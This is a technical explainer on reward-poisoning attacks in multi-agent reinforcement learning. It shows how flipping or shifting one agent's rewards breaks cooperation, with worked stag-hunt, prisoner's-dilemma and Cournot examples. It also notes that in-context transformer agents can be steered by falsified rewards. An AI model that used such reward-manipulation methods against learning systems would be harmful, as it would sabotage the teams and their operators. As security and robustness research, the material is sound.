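# Flipping One Agent's Reward in a Cooperative Multi-Agent System

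## What is altered, when, and what counts as leaving the cooperative equilibrium

In a cooperative multi-agent system, several programs, called agents, share an environment and learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. These reward every agent for working towards a common result. Flipping one agent's reward means replacing each reward $r$ it receives with $-r$, so that it learns to seek what it used to avoid, while its teammates' rewards are left unchanged. Whether the group then stops cooperating depends on which reward is flipped, when it is flipped, and which agents can still learn afterwards.

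### Agents, rewards and equilibria

The usual model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the environment can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. At step $t$ the agent sees the state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ with the probability that its policy, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, assigns to it. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward $r_t$. The agent's objective is the expected return, a sum of rewards in which later ones usually count for less:

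$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) notes that learners typically do not know any agent's reward function, including their own, and only observe the rewards they receive after each action. Those rewards are therefore a learner's only evidence of what its designers want, so tampering with them is a direct way to misdirect it.

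With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. All agents act at once, and $a$ now denotes their joint action. This action changes the state from $s$ to $s'$, and each agent $i$ receives its own reward $R_i(s, a, s')$. If all the reward functions are identical, the agents share a team reward. If the rewards always sum to zero, the game is zero-sum. A general-sum game places no restriction on the rewards. In many tasks an agent sees only part of the state, so its policy depends on its own observations $o_i$.

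Level-based foraging is a grid world in which agents gather items, some of which take more than one agent to lift. One version gives every agent +1 whenever any agent collects an item, and another gives +1 only to the agents that took part. This choice can affect cooperation even without an attacker. In a simulated kitchen, *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) found that cooperation vanished when the same total credit went only to the acting chef.

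If two agents share a team reward $r$ and one agent's reward is flipped, their rewards become $r$ and $-r$, and a game of pure common interest becomes zero-sum. In a larger team, the altered agent's interest is directly opposed to that of all the others, who still share the reward $r$.

What the agents should do in such a game depends on what the others do. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, and $U_i$ for agent $i$'s expected return. A best response is a policy that gives the agent most against those particular others:

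$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria with different returns. The cooperative equilibrium is the one with high joint return that the designers intended the agents to reach.

Under a team reward, a cooperative equilibrium always exists if some joint policy achieves the highest return, because no agent can then gain by changing its policy alone. Social dilemmas have no such guarantee. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by testifying, whatever the other does. Mutual silence is therefore not an equilibrium of the game played once, even though both suspects serve one year if they keep silent and two if they both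 testify. The paper also studies sequential social dilemmas, where cooperating takes a long series of learned moves rather than a single choice. In its Gathering game, for instance, two agents collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out of play.

Albrecht and colleagues describe the "folk theorems" of game theory, which show how repeated interaction can sustain cooperation that would otherwise fail. Far-sighted agents can maintain a good outcome if all of them are ready to punish any agent that deviates by holding it to the lowest return they can force on it. This threat depends on the deviator's own reward. If that reward is reversed, the agent seeks a low return as measured by its original reward, so the threatened punishment becomes an incentive to deviate.

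Most cooperative teams learn by centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use information that no single agent will have later, such as the full state or every agent's actions. A common design adds a critic, a network that estimates the value $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ of the joint action and guides the updates to each agent's policy. At execution the critic is not used, and each agent acts on its own observation, $a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the algorithms MADDPG, COMA, QMIX and MAPPO in this family. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) contrasts it with systems that stay centralised after deployment and with those that are never centralised. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives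 the widest definition, which covers any information or coordination used during learning that is unavailable at execution. The reward often fits this definition too, since the deployed policy $\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$ does not take it as an input.

### When a reversed reward changes behaviour

A frozen policy is a fixed function from observations to actions. If rewards are not among its inputs, reversing them at test time (after deployment) does not change its actions.

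*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four events. The environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation, the environment receives the agent's action, and the agent receives a reward. An attacker can corrupt any of these. A false observation changes the action, and a false action changes the next state. A false reward $r_t^\dagger$ arrives after the action and affects neither the next state, which the environment draws from $P(s_t, a_t)$, nor the next action, which the agent draws from $\pi(o_{t+1})$.

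Flipping an agent's reward when its policy is frozen changes only the score. This can mislead anyone reading results, because McMahan and colleagues compute the victim's value from the rewards it receives under attack, so the flip can register as heavy damage even though every robot moves exactly as before.

An agent with frozen weights can still respond to altered rewards if its policy takes past rewards as input. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, observe that ordinary policies, which depend only on the current state, behave independently of test-time rewards. An agent that learns in context, by contrast, is a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that takes a record $D$ of past states, actions and rewards and infers from it which action earns the most reward. Its policy has the form $\pi_\theta(a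 \mid D, s)$, so false rewards in the record change what the agent does next even though the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. Ruling out an effect in a deployed system therefore requires checking that no past reward feeds into the next decision, as well as that the weights are fixed.

Apart from that exception, a test-time flip matters in two situations.

The more obvious one is that learning continues after deployment. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, call such systems "ever-learning" and point to recommenders that treat clicks as rewards. Their real-world example of corruption through user feedback is the chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. In their formal model the agent runs Q-learning: it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action and,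 after every step, moves that estimate part of the way towards

$$r_t + \delta_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a').$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the amount the attacker adds to the reward, and its size never exceeds a limit $\Delta$. Flipping the reward means setting $\delta_t = -2r_t$, so $\Delta$ must be at least twice the largest reward, $2r_{\max}$.

Zhang and colleagues prove that tampering fails in the long run if $\Delta$ is below a threshold $\Delta_1$, which equals $(1-\gamma)/2$ times the smallest gap in any state between the values of the best and second-best actions. This guarantee never covers a complete flip, which requires a $\Delta$ of $2r_{\max}$. Values lie between $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $+r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the gap is at most $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and the threshold is at most $r_{\max}$.

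A full and lasting flip is a new reward function, and under the usual conditions Q-learning will find the optimal policy for it, though this may take a long time. Zhang and colleagues show that attacks that ignore the learner's progress, as a plain flip does, can need a number of steps exponential in the number of states, while an attacker who adjusts to the learner's estimates can succeed in polynomially many. Their analysis covers a single learner in a fixed environment. In a team, the other agents are part of the environment, so if they are also learning, the environment changes while the altered agent learns.

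The other situation involves no learning in the field at all. Somebody takes one agent, retrains it on the reversed reward while the teammates' policies stay fixed, and puts it back. With $U$ for the team return, the retrained agent approximates

$$\pi_i^\dagger \in \arg\min_{\pi_i} U(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

which is a best response to the frozen teammates under the opposite objective. Because $\pi_{-i}$ does not move, this is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and any standard algorithm will serve.

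Frozen teammates may still respond to the retrained agent. A policy can depend on what has happened so far, like tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move, so the teammates' actions can change even though their policies do not. These changes may not be for the better. Albrecht and colleagues list as one limit of equilibrium solutions that an equilibrium does not specify what to do after histories that never occur when everyone follows it. A retrained agent can produce such histories, and the teammates had little incentive during training to handle them well.

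Tampering before deployment is a different attack from either of these. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests both tampering during training and an attack on a trained team. Its reward test flips the sign of the largest $k$ per cent of rewards in each training episode. At $k = 0$ training is normal, and at $k = 100$ the team learns to minimise its own reward. Centralised training usually has one total reward, so this corrupts the signal for every agent, and all their policies are already damaged at release. In its action test, a single "traitor" learns from the negative of the team reward among teammates whose policies are intact and fixed. Both tests involve negating the team reward, but we can infer little about one from the results of the other.

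### Where the field files this attack

Researchers commonly separate attacks made during training from attacks made at test time, and a test-time reward flip fits neither group well. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) class reward poisoning as a training-time attack and describe test-time attacks as working mainly through observations or actions. Only one of the eight earlier attacks they compare targets rewards, and it does so during training. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks during execution that drew on 57 papers, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) distinguish five routes: perturbing actions, perturbing observations, perturbing communications, sending malicious communications, and "natural adversarial examples", in which an adversary acts within the environment to bring about states the target handles badly.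 The list does not include altering the reward signal, and reward appears only as the attacker's objective, for example to minimise the target's return.

Given the frozen-policy argument, that omission is reasonable, but it means that much of the evidence on reversed rewards is classified under other names. A traitor retrained on the negative team reward is listed as an action attack or an adversarial policy, because only its actions affect its teammates. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts attacks by the component they target (state, action, reward or model) and likewise finds relatively few aimed at rewards or actions. Broad robustness tests don't fill the gap. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments with 13 kinds of disturbance, of which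 six affected observations, six affected actions, one affected the environment and none affected rewards. They also found that robustness to one kind of disturbance often doesn't carry over to another, which is a reason not to extrapolate their results to reward changes.

### Who reverses the reward, and whose reward it is

In the models of Zhang and colleagues and of McMahan and colleagues, an outside attacker sits between the environment and the agent and rewrites the signal before it reaches the agent. The victim unknowingly learns from false data, so the attack takes effect only as fast as the victim learns. Zhang and colleagues cap the size of each change to the reward, and McMahan and colleagues restrict each manipulation to a feasible set, for example those that would not raise suspicion. The attacker's goal also does not have to be a flip. McMahan and colleagues allow any objective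 that depends on the state, the action and the received reward, including one that rewards the attacker each time the victim takes a prescribed action.

A malicious participant doesn't need to intercept anything, and it can arrive with its hostile policy already trained, so teammates see no gradual decline that would give them time to notice or adjust. *PIMbot* (2023) studies such an attacker, a robot in a group facing a social dilemma, which manipulates the outcome through its policy or through the incentives in the group's reward function. The same manipulation can also help the group by speeding up convergence to the best joint outcome. When teammates are frozen, the difference between an outside attacker and a malicious participant shrinks over time, because a victim that has fully learned from a reversed team reward also minimises the team return. The difference matters much more while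 learning is under way.

Which reward is flipped can matter as much as who flipped it. Under a shared reward, an agent's own reward and the team reward are the same number, so reversing one agent's copy sets it against the team. When agents have individual rewards, flipping an agent's own reward has a different effect from giving it the negative of the team reward. In the foraging game with individual pay, an agent with its own reward flipped loses a point each time it helps to collect an item, so it does best by staying out of the way. An agent given the negative of the team reward loses a point whenever any agent collects an item, so obstructing the others becomes worthwhile. An idle agent can still make the task fail if the items are too heavy for the rest to collect. With redundancy, meaning more agents than the task needs, idleness may barely affect the team's performance, while obstruction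 could still reduce it a great deal.

### Measuring the distance from cooperation

One way to measure closeness to equilibrium is the ε-Nash equilibrium from game theory, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. Even when ε is small, payoffs can be far from those at an exact equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues give a two-player game whose only equilibrium pays each player 100, while another outcome, with ε equal to 1, pays each player 1. Flipping one agent's reward makes ε even less reliable because it changes the game and therefore the set of equilibria. The agents may reach an exact equilibrium of the altered game, where ε is zero, and have stopped cooperating entirely. A useful measure therefore has to compare their behavior with the original cooperative equilibrium.

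Most experimenters track the team return instead, which they have to compute from the original rewards. If $n$ agents shared a return $U$ and one of them now receives $-U$, the sum of what they receive is $(n-2)U$, which is always zero for a pair. Even when computed correctly, the team return combines the loss of the flipped agent's help with the harm it does, and separating the two requires a comparison with a team in which that agent stays idle. A stable return is also weak evidence of a stable equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues warn that returns can level off during learning even though the joint policy meets none of the formal criteria for having converged to a solution.

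Success rates and win rates are easier to interpret but coarser. A team that is stronger than it needs to be may keep winning every match while taking longer and losing more units, so its win rate won't drop until that extra strength is gone. If the team can barely manage the task, a minor disturbance can make the rate collapse.

Researchers can trace how the damage spreads by measuring how much the teammates' actions change. Frozen teammates, by definition, have the same action probabilities given the same history of observations, so any change in their actions comes from the new situations the altered agent has put them in. If the teammates are still learning, their policies may have changed too. In both cases, the size of the change doesn't indicate whether it was good or bad, because teammates that reorganise to cover for a saboteur will change their actions a lot, while teammates whose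 usual routine leads them into a trap will hardly change theirs.

The last measure is recovery once the flip ends. Li and colleagues separate robustness, the expected return while a disturbance lasts, from resilience, the return afterwards. They define resilience by starting an episode in the disturbed state $s_u$ at time $t_u$ and letting the policy run with no further interference:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s_u\right].$$

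The policy $\pi$ is the same before and after. This suits a team with frozen policies, which only has to recover from a bad state. It doesn't account for agents that were learning during the flip, because their policies have changed as well as the state. Even from an ordinary starting state, with every reward restored, such a team may still fail to cooperate until it relearns how.

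## What one flipped payoff does in two-player games

A single-round game with two players and two actions each can be solved by hand, so we can trace how flipping one agent's reward affects its teammate and calculate the exact loss. We did the calculations for the three games below ourselves, and we credit published results to their authors by name. In each game, player 1 is the agent with the flipped reward, and player 2 keeps its own payoffs. The joint payoff is the sum of both players' payoffs under the original rewards.

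### The stag hunt

Two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters and gives each a payoff of 5. Either hunter can catch a hare alone for a payoff of 1. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Original payoffs | Player 1 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| stag | stag | 5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| stag | hare | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| hare | stag | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
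| hare | hare | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |

The original game has two pure equilibria, where each player picks one action with certainty. In one, both players hunt stag for a joint payoff of 10, and in the other, both hunt hare for a joint payoff of 2.

In some stag hunts, cooperation fails even when no payoff is flipped. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyzes one where hunting stag together yields 4, hunting hare yields 3, and hunting stag alone yields 1. Learners that keep making occasional random choices end up hunting hare almost all the time. The paper's test squares the loss to a player who deviates alone from each equilibrium and selects the equilibrium with the larger square. Here that is hare, with 4 against 1 for stag. In the game above, stag has 16 and hare has 1, so cooperation is robust before the flip and we can attribute what follows to the flip.

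If both players hunt stag, player 1 now switches to hare, because −1 beats −5. Player 2 is then hunting stag alone, so it switches to hare and gets 1 instead of 0. With player 2 on hare, player 1 prefers to hunt stag alone, for 0 instead of −1. Player 2 then switches back to stag for 5, which returns both players to stag. In each of the four outcomes, one player gains by switching, so no pure equilibrium remains.

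The one equilibrium left is mixed: both players choose at random. Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 hunts stag and $q$ the probability that player 2 does. Each must leave the other indifferent between its two actions:

$$5p = 1, \qquad -5q = -1, \qquad\text{so}\quad p = q = \tfrac15.$$

They now catch a stag in one round out of 25. Measured by the original rewards, each player averages 1, and the joint payoff falls from 10 to 2. The original game also had this mixed equilibrium, since changing the sign of player 1's payoffs doesn't change when player 1 is indifferent. The flip removes the two pure equilibria.

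This result does not depend on the exact payoffs. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, sort such games by which action each player prefers against each action of the other. A flip reverses both of player 1's preferences, so it turns every coordination game, including the stag hunt, into what they call a discoordination game, which has a single mixed equilibrium and no pure one. Larger games can also lose their pure equilibria. Congestion games, in which players share resources that slow down as more players use them, always have a pure equilibrium, but Gairing (2008) shows in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* that it can disappear when only one player has some chance of being malicious.

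The first way an altered reward spreads is through the other agent's response, as player 2's part in the collapse shows. Player 2's own reward and learning algorithm are unchanged. It gives up the stag because hunting stag yields $5p$, hunting hare yields 1, and $p$ has fallen below $1/5$. An engineer who inspected player 2 would find it responding correctly to its partner.

This kind of spread has a threshold. If a fault made player 1 hunt hare in half of all rounds, the joint payoff would drop to 5.5, but player 2 would keep hunting stag, because it does better with hare only when $p$ is below 1/5. With Garrido-Merchán's payoffs, player 2 would switch to hare once $p$ fell below 2/3.

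Player 2's switch also limits the loss. If player 2 is frozen on stag, player 1 switches to hare and stays there, player 2 gets nothing, and the joint payoff is 1 instead of 2. More generally, let $h$ be the value of a hare and $l$ be what a lone stag hunter gets. The joint payoff is $2h$ if player 2 learns to play the equilibrium and $h + l$ if it is frozen, so learning raises the joint payoff by $h - l$.

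### The prisoner's dilemma

The flip has a quite different effect here. The payoffs come from Clifton and Riché's version of the game in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Original payoffs | Player 1 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| cooperate | defect | −3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| defect | cooperate | 0, −3 | 0, −3 |
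| defect | defect | −2, −2 | 2, −2 |

In the original game, defecting is dominant for both players because it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. After the flip, cooperating is dominant for player 1, who gets 1 instead of 0 if player 2 cooperates and 3 instead of 2 if player 2 defects. Player 2 still prefers to defect. In the original payoffs, player 1 then gets −3 and player 2 gets 0, for a joint payoff of −3. This is worse than mutual cooperation (−2) but better than mutual defection (−4), so a flipped agent does not always minimize the joint payoff.

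This happens because player 1 is now trying to minimize its *own* original payoff, and −3 is the lowest it can get. Its teammate isn't harmed. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) uses the term residual welfare for the payoffs of everyone except one chosen player, and here the flip raises it from −1 to 0. Under the rewards they now receive, both players get the most the game can give them, so neither has a reason to change its action.

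*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) traces social dilemmas to two motives, which help to explain the contrast with the stag hunt. Fear means preferring mutual defection to being exploited, and greed means preferring to exploit a cooperator over cooperating with it. Flipping an agent's payoff reverses both preferences. A stag hunter has fear but no greed, so a flipped one has greed but no fear. It defects when its partner cooperates and cooperates when its partner defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent starts with both motives and the flip removes both, so it cooperates unconditionally.

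Whether the flip does damage depends on how the players were behaving before it. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the game played once, so two ordinary learners may well have been defecting already, in which case the flip raises the joint payoff from −4 to −3. Gairing shows a similar result for congestion games, where malicious players can improve the worst equilibrium.

If the players were cooperating before the flip, something beyond the single-round payoffs must have kept them cooperating, such as the threat of retaliation in a repeated game. The flip removes that threat because player 1 now cooperates regardless, so player 2 can defect without being punished. Player 2's incentive to defect within a single round stays the same, since it gains exactly 1 by defecting whatever player 1 does.

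It also means that learning makes things worse here. If player 2 always cooperates, player 1 prefers to cooperate too, and the joint payoff stays at −2. It falls to −3 only if player 2 can learn.

A frozen player 2 that follows tit-for-tat, repeating player 1's last move, does worse still. On the flipped scale, steady cooperation earns player 1 a reward of 1 per round. Steady defection earns 0 in the first round and 2 in every later one, because player 2's retaliation has become a prize. With discount factor $\gamma$, defection is better when

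$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is, when } \gamma > \tfrac12.$$

A reasonably patient altered agent therefore defects forever. The other agent's policy, which protected cooperation against a selfish partner, now leads to a joint payoff of −4 from the second round on, the worst in the game.

An agent with its own payoff flipped cooperates in this game, but an agent trained on the negative of the other player's reward always defects, because defecting lowers the other player's payoff by 2 whatever that player does. Clifton and Riché's agents have a second policy, for punishing defectors, that is trained this way. An agent trained on the negative of the joint payoff also always defects. Either of these agents produces mutual defection and −4 when paired with a learning player 2.

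### A shared payoff

In the third game, the two players share a team reward. Each presses a left or right button, and both receive 1 if they press the same one and 0 otherwise. They have settled on left, so the team payoff is 1. From here on, the team payoff is counted only once because every player receives the same amount.

Flipping player 1's payoff makes the game zero-sum. Player 1 wants a mismatch and player 2 wants a match, so in the only equilibrium both press left or right at random and match half the time. The team payoff falls to 1/2. If player 2 is frozen on left, player 1 presses right every time and the team payoff is 0.

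That learning helps here is no accident. Write $U(x, y)$ for the original team payoff when the altered player uses policy $x$ and its teammate uses $y$. Against a teammate frozen at $\bar y$, the altered player can push the payoff down to $\min_x U(x, \bar y)$, and

$$\min_x U(x,\bar y)\;\le\;\max_y \min_x U(x,y) = v.$$

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the team gets $v$ at every equilibrium of the flipped game. So in a two-player game with a shared payoff, a teammate that reaches equilibrium by learning never ends up worse than one that keeps any fixed policy. This argument doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma because its players have separate rewards.

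### Circling instead of settling

The minimax argument assumes that the learners reach the equilibrium, and they may not. The smallest example replaces the two buttons with two numbers. Agent 1 controls $x$, agent 2 controls $y$, and the shared payoff is $xy$. A gradient learner nudges its own number in whichever direction raises its payoff, with step size $\eta$. If both want $xy$ to be large, they are climbing the same hill. Flip agent 1 and the updates become

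$$x \leftarrow x - \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta x.$$

The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, but each update moves the agents at right angles to the direction of that point. Their squared distance from it therefore rises slightly, from $x^2+y^2$ to $(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$. Garrido-Merchán computes the mirror-image case, with the other agent's payoff flipped. Starting from (1, 1) with $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows from 1.41 to 3.83 in 200 steps. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't stop it.

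*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) describes two extreme kinds of game. In a potential game, all the agents' gradients are slopes of one function, so following them moves the agents steadily down or up that function. In a Hamiltonian game, some quantity stays constant when the steps are infinitely small, and the agents circle forever. Most games mix the two kinds. Flipping one agent's payoff in the $xy$ game changes it from a pure potential game to a pure Hamiltonian game, in which the constant quantity is $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$.

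For games with two actions each, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, give a simple test. With $r_{ij}$ as player 1's payoff when it takes action $i$ and player 2 takes action $j$, define

$$u = r_{11} + r_{22} - r_{12} - r_{21},$$

and define $u'$ in the same way from player 2's payoffs. This number measures how much a player's preference between its actions depends on what the other is doing. If $uu'$ is positive, gradient learners settle on a definite pair of policies. If it is negative, they can orbit. When the payoff is shared, $u = u'$ and the product can't be negative. Flipping player 1 changes $u$ to $-u$, and with it the sign of the product. In the stag hunt the product goes from 25 to −25. In the prisoner's dilemma both numbers are zero, which is why the flipped players there go straight to their new actions and stay.

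Their equations also give the path the stag hunters take from full cooperation (again this text's calculation, with infinitely small steps). Player 1 quickly abandons the stag. Player 2 is slow to follow, and the joint payoff briefly falls to about 1.03, hardly better than with a frozen teammate. Player 2 then drifts towards hare, and the pair enter a loop in which each player's probability of hunting stag swings between 0 and 2/5. The joint payoff varies between 1.75 and 2.48 around the loop and averages exactly 2. This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' theorem that average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium even when the policies never converge.

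Whether players circle depends on the learning rule. Pangallo and colleagues find cycles, and sometimes chaos, when players in discoordination games adapt quickly, while players that respond weakly to payoffs settle on a random mixture of actions. Fictitious play, a classical rule in which each player responds to the other's whole record of past actions, converges in these games. Gradient learners can also be made to converge with the extragradient method, in which each agent takes a trial step, computes the gradient there and applies it from the original point. In Garrido-Merchán's example, this method turns the outward spiral into an inward one, and the distance shrinks to 0.52 after 200 steps.

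### One against the rest of the team

Game theorists study a team of $n$ agents with one flipped member as an adversarial team game. The payoffs don't sum to zero, since $n-1$ agents receive $r$ and one receives $-r$, but multiplying the flipped agent's payoff by $n-1$ makes the sum zero without changing that agent's choices.

Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* that a team can be treated as one player if its members can communicate without restriction. The two-player results would then apply to the loyal agents, but agents that each act on their own observations usually can't communicate that freely.

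In a three-agent version of the button game, everyone gets 1 only if all three press the same button. If agent 1's reward is then flipped, agents 2 and 3 can secure 1/2 by tossing a shared coin that agent 1 doesn't see, because they always press the same button and agent 1 matches them half the time. If they have to randomise separately, the best they can guarantee is 1/4. This is the value of what Anagnostides and colleagues call the team-maxmin equilibrium, the best result the team can secure without coordinating its random choices. No Nash equilibrium is better for the team, and some can be much worse.

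The button game has a bad equilibrium. Suppose agents 2 and 3 press left and agent 1 presses right. The team gets 0, and neither loyal agent can improve on that alone, because moving to right separates it from its partner. So the outcome with frozen teammates is also an equilibrium when the teammates learn. Gradient learners that start with all three on left reach this equilibrium, because agent 1 moves to right and neither teammate ever gains by following it alone. The two-player guarantee that learning to equilibrium can only help does not apply here unless the team finds a good equilibrium.

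Random exploration can get the loyal agents to switch from left to right, but only if they explore more than the altered agent. If each loyal agent randomly presses right with probability $\varepsilon$ and agent 1 randomly presses left with probability $\delta$, then agent 2 gets a match with probability $(1-\delta)\varepsilon$ by pressing right and $\delta(1-\varepsilon)$ by pressing left. Pressing right is better only when $\varepsilon > \delta$.

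Gradient learners won't find the better equilibrium either, in which all three agents press at random. Near it, if agent 2 starts to press left slightly more often, agent 3 has a reason to do the same, and the two reinforce each other. This pushes play away from the equilibrium even with infinitely small steps, so the extragradient correction doesn't fix it. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2021) proves a general version for plain gradient learning: from almost every starting point, it misses any fully mixed equilibrium in which one team member fixing its action would give a teammate a reason to change its policy. The paper also shows that the extragradient method and two other standard corrections fail in a matching game between two teams of two. Under certain conditions, pulling each policy towards a slowly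 moving estimate of the equilibrium can restore convergence from nearby starting points. In the three-agent button game, reaching the random equilibrium would still leave the team with a quarter of what it earned before the flip.

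## Proofs that altering one agent's reward can move the whole group

In the two-action games, flipping one payoff changes how everyone plays, but each game has to be solved separately. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a broad class of games with any number of agents, an attacker who falsifies one agent's rewards can make the whole group settle on a different equilibrium, whichever convergent learning algorithm the agents use. This is limited evidence about a reward flip in a cooperative team, because the agents in these games mostly pursue their own payoffs and the attacker shifts the altered agent's payoff function sideways instead of reversing its sign.

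### Games with a single equilibrium

Each agent $i$ in these games chooses a number $x_i$ from a continuous range, such as a quantity to produce. Write $v_i(x)$ for the slope of agent $i$'s payoff $u_i$ with respect to its own choice. The game is strongly monotone if there is a constant $\beta > 0$ such that, for any two joint choices $x$ and $x'$,

$$\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)\,\big(v_i(x') - v_i(x)\big) \le -\beta\,\lVert x' - x\rVert^2.$$

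Strong monotonicity means that when the joint choice moves in any direction, the agents' slopes change to push it back, and the push grows at least in proportion to the distance. Every agent's payoff then has a single peak for any fixed choice by the others, and the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. The class includes Cournot competition, in which firms decide how much to produce, and some contests in which agents spend effort to win a prize. It excludes the stag hunt, which has two pure equilibria, so an attacker can push the group from one to the other. In a strongly monotone game, the attacker has to create a new equilibrium.

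The agents learn only from observed payoffs, a setting called bandit feedback, and needn't know that other agents exist. An agent can still work out which direction increases its payoff by trying nearby values. In one dimension, it plays its current value plus or minus a small amount $A$, with the sign chosen at random, then multiplies the payoff by that sign ($+1$ or $-1$) and divides by $A$. Averaging the results over many rounds gives an estimate of the payoff's slope.

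Yao and colleagues measure the speed of such learning with an exponent $\alpha$. The expected squared distance from the equilibrium $x^*$ after $t$ rounds is at most a constant times $t^{-2\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means faster learning. The best possible value in this setting is 1/4, which the MD-SCB algorithm achieves. The agents may run different algorithms, as long as their joint play converges.

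### A shift that pays for itself

The attacker picks one agent $k$ and replaces its payoff function with

$$\tilde u_k(x_k, x_{-k}) = u_k(x_k + \delta,\, x_{-k}) + \Delta(x_{-k}).$$

The shift $\delta$ moves the peak. If the agent's true best response to the others is $B$, its best response under the false payoffs is $B - \delta$. A shift alone would be expensive, because an agent that had settled at $B - \delta$ would have to go on receiving the payoff that belongs to $B$ in every round. The offset removes this cost:

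$$\Delta(x_{-k}) = u_k(B - \delta,\, x_{-k}) - u_k(B,\, x_{-k}).$$

This term depends only on the other agents' choices, so it does not change which action agent $k$ prefers. It lowers the whole false payoff curve until its peak touches the true curve. The false and true payoffs are equal at $B - \delta$, so the attacker does not need to alter the payoff there. The attacker still has to stay in place, because otherwise an agent that moved above $B - \delta$ would discover that doing so increases its payoff.

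To do this, the attacker must know agent $k$'s payoff function and see everyone's choices in each round before falsifying the payoff. It doesn't need to know the other agents' payoffs and doesn't change them. The other agents change their choices because they respond to agent $k$, as the second hunter did in the stag hunt.

### Ten firms in one market

Yao and colleagues' main example is a Cournot market. The price falls as total output rises, and firm $i$'s profit is

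$$u_i = x_i\Big(a - b\sum_j x_j\Big) - c\,x_i,$$

with $a = 10$, $b = 0.05$ and a cost $c$ of 1 per unit. With ten firms, each produces 16.36 units at equilibrium and earns 13.39. The market is theirs, while the choice of $\delta = 5$ and the arithmetic that follows are not.

For given output by its rivals, a firm's profit is $bB^2 - b(x - B)^2$, a parabola with its peak at $B$. Putting this into the attack gives a simple correction:

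$$\tilde u_k - u_k = -2b\delta\,\big(x_k - (B - \delta)\big).$$

With $\delta = 5$, the attacker subtracts 0.5 from the firm's reported profit for every unit the firm produces above the new target and adds 0.5 for every unit below it. This is equivalent to a tax of 0.5 per unit plus a refund that doesn't depend on the firm's own output. In the first round the firm is 5 units above its target, so the attacker reports a profit of 10.89 instead of 13.39.

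The altered firm cuts its output. This raises the price, so the other firms produce slightly more, which lowers the altered firm's best response further. At the new equilibrium, the altered firm produces 7.27 units and each of the others produces 17.27, up from 16.36. In general, the altered firm's output changes by $-2\delta n/(n+1)$ and each other firm's by $2\delta/(n+1)$, so the altered firm's output changes by almost twice the shift the attacker applied.

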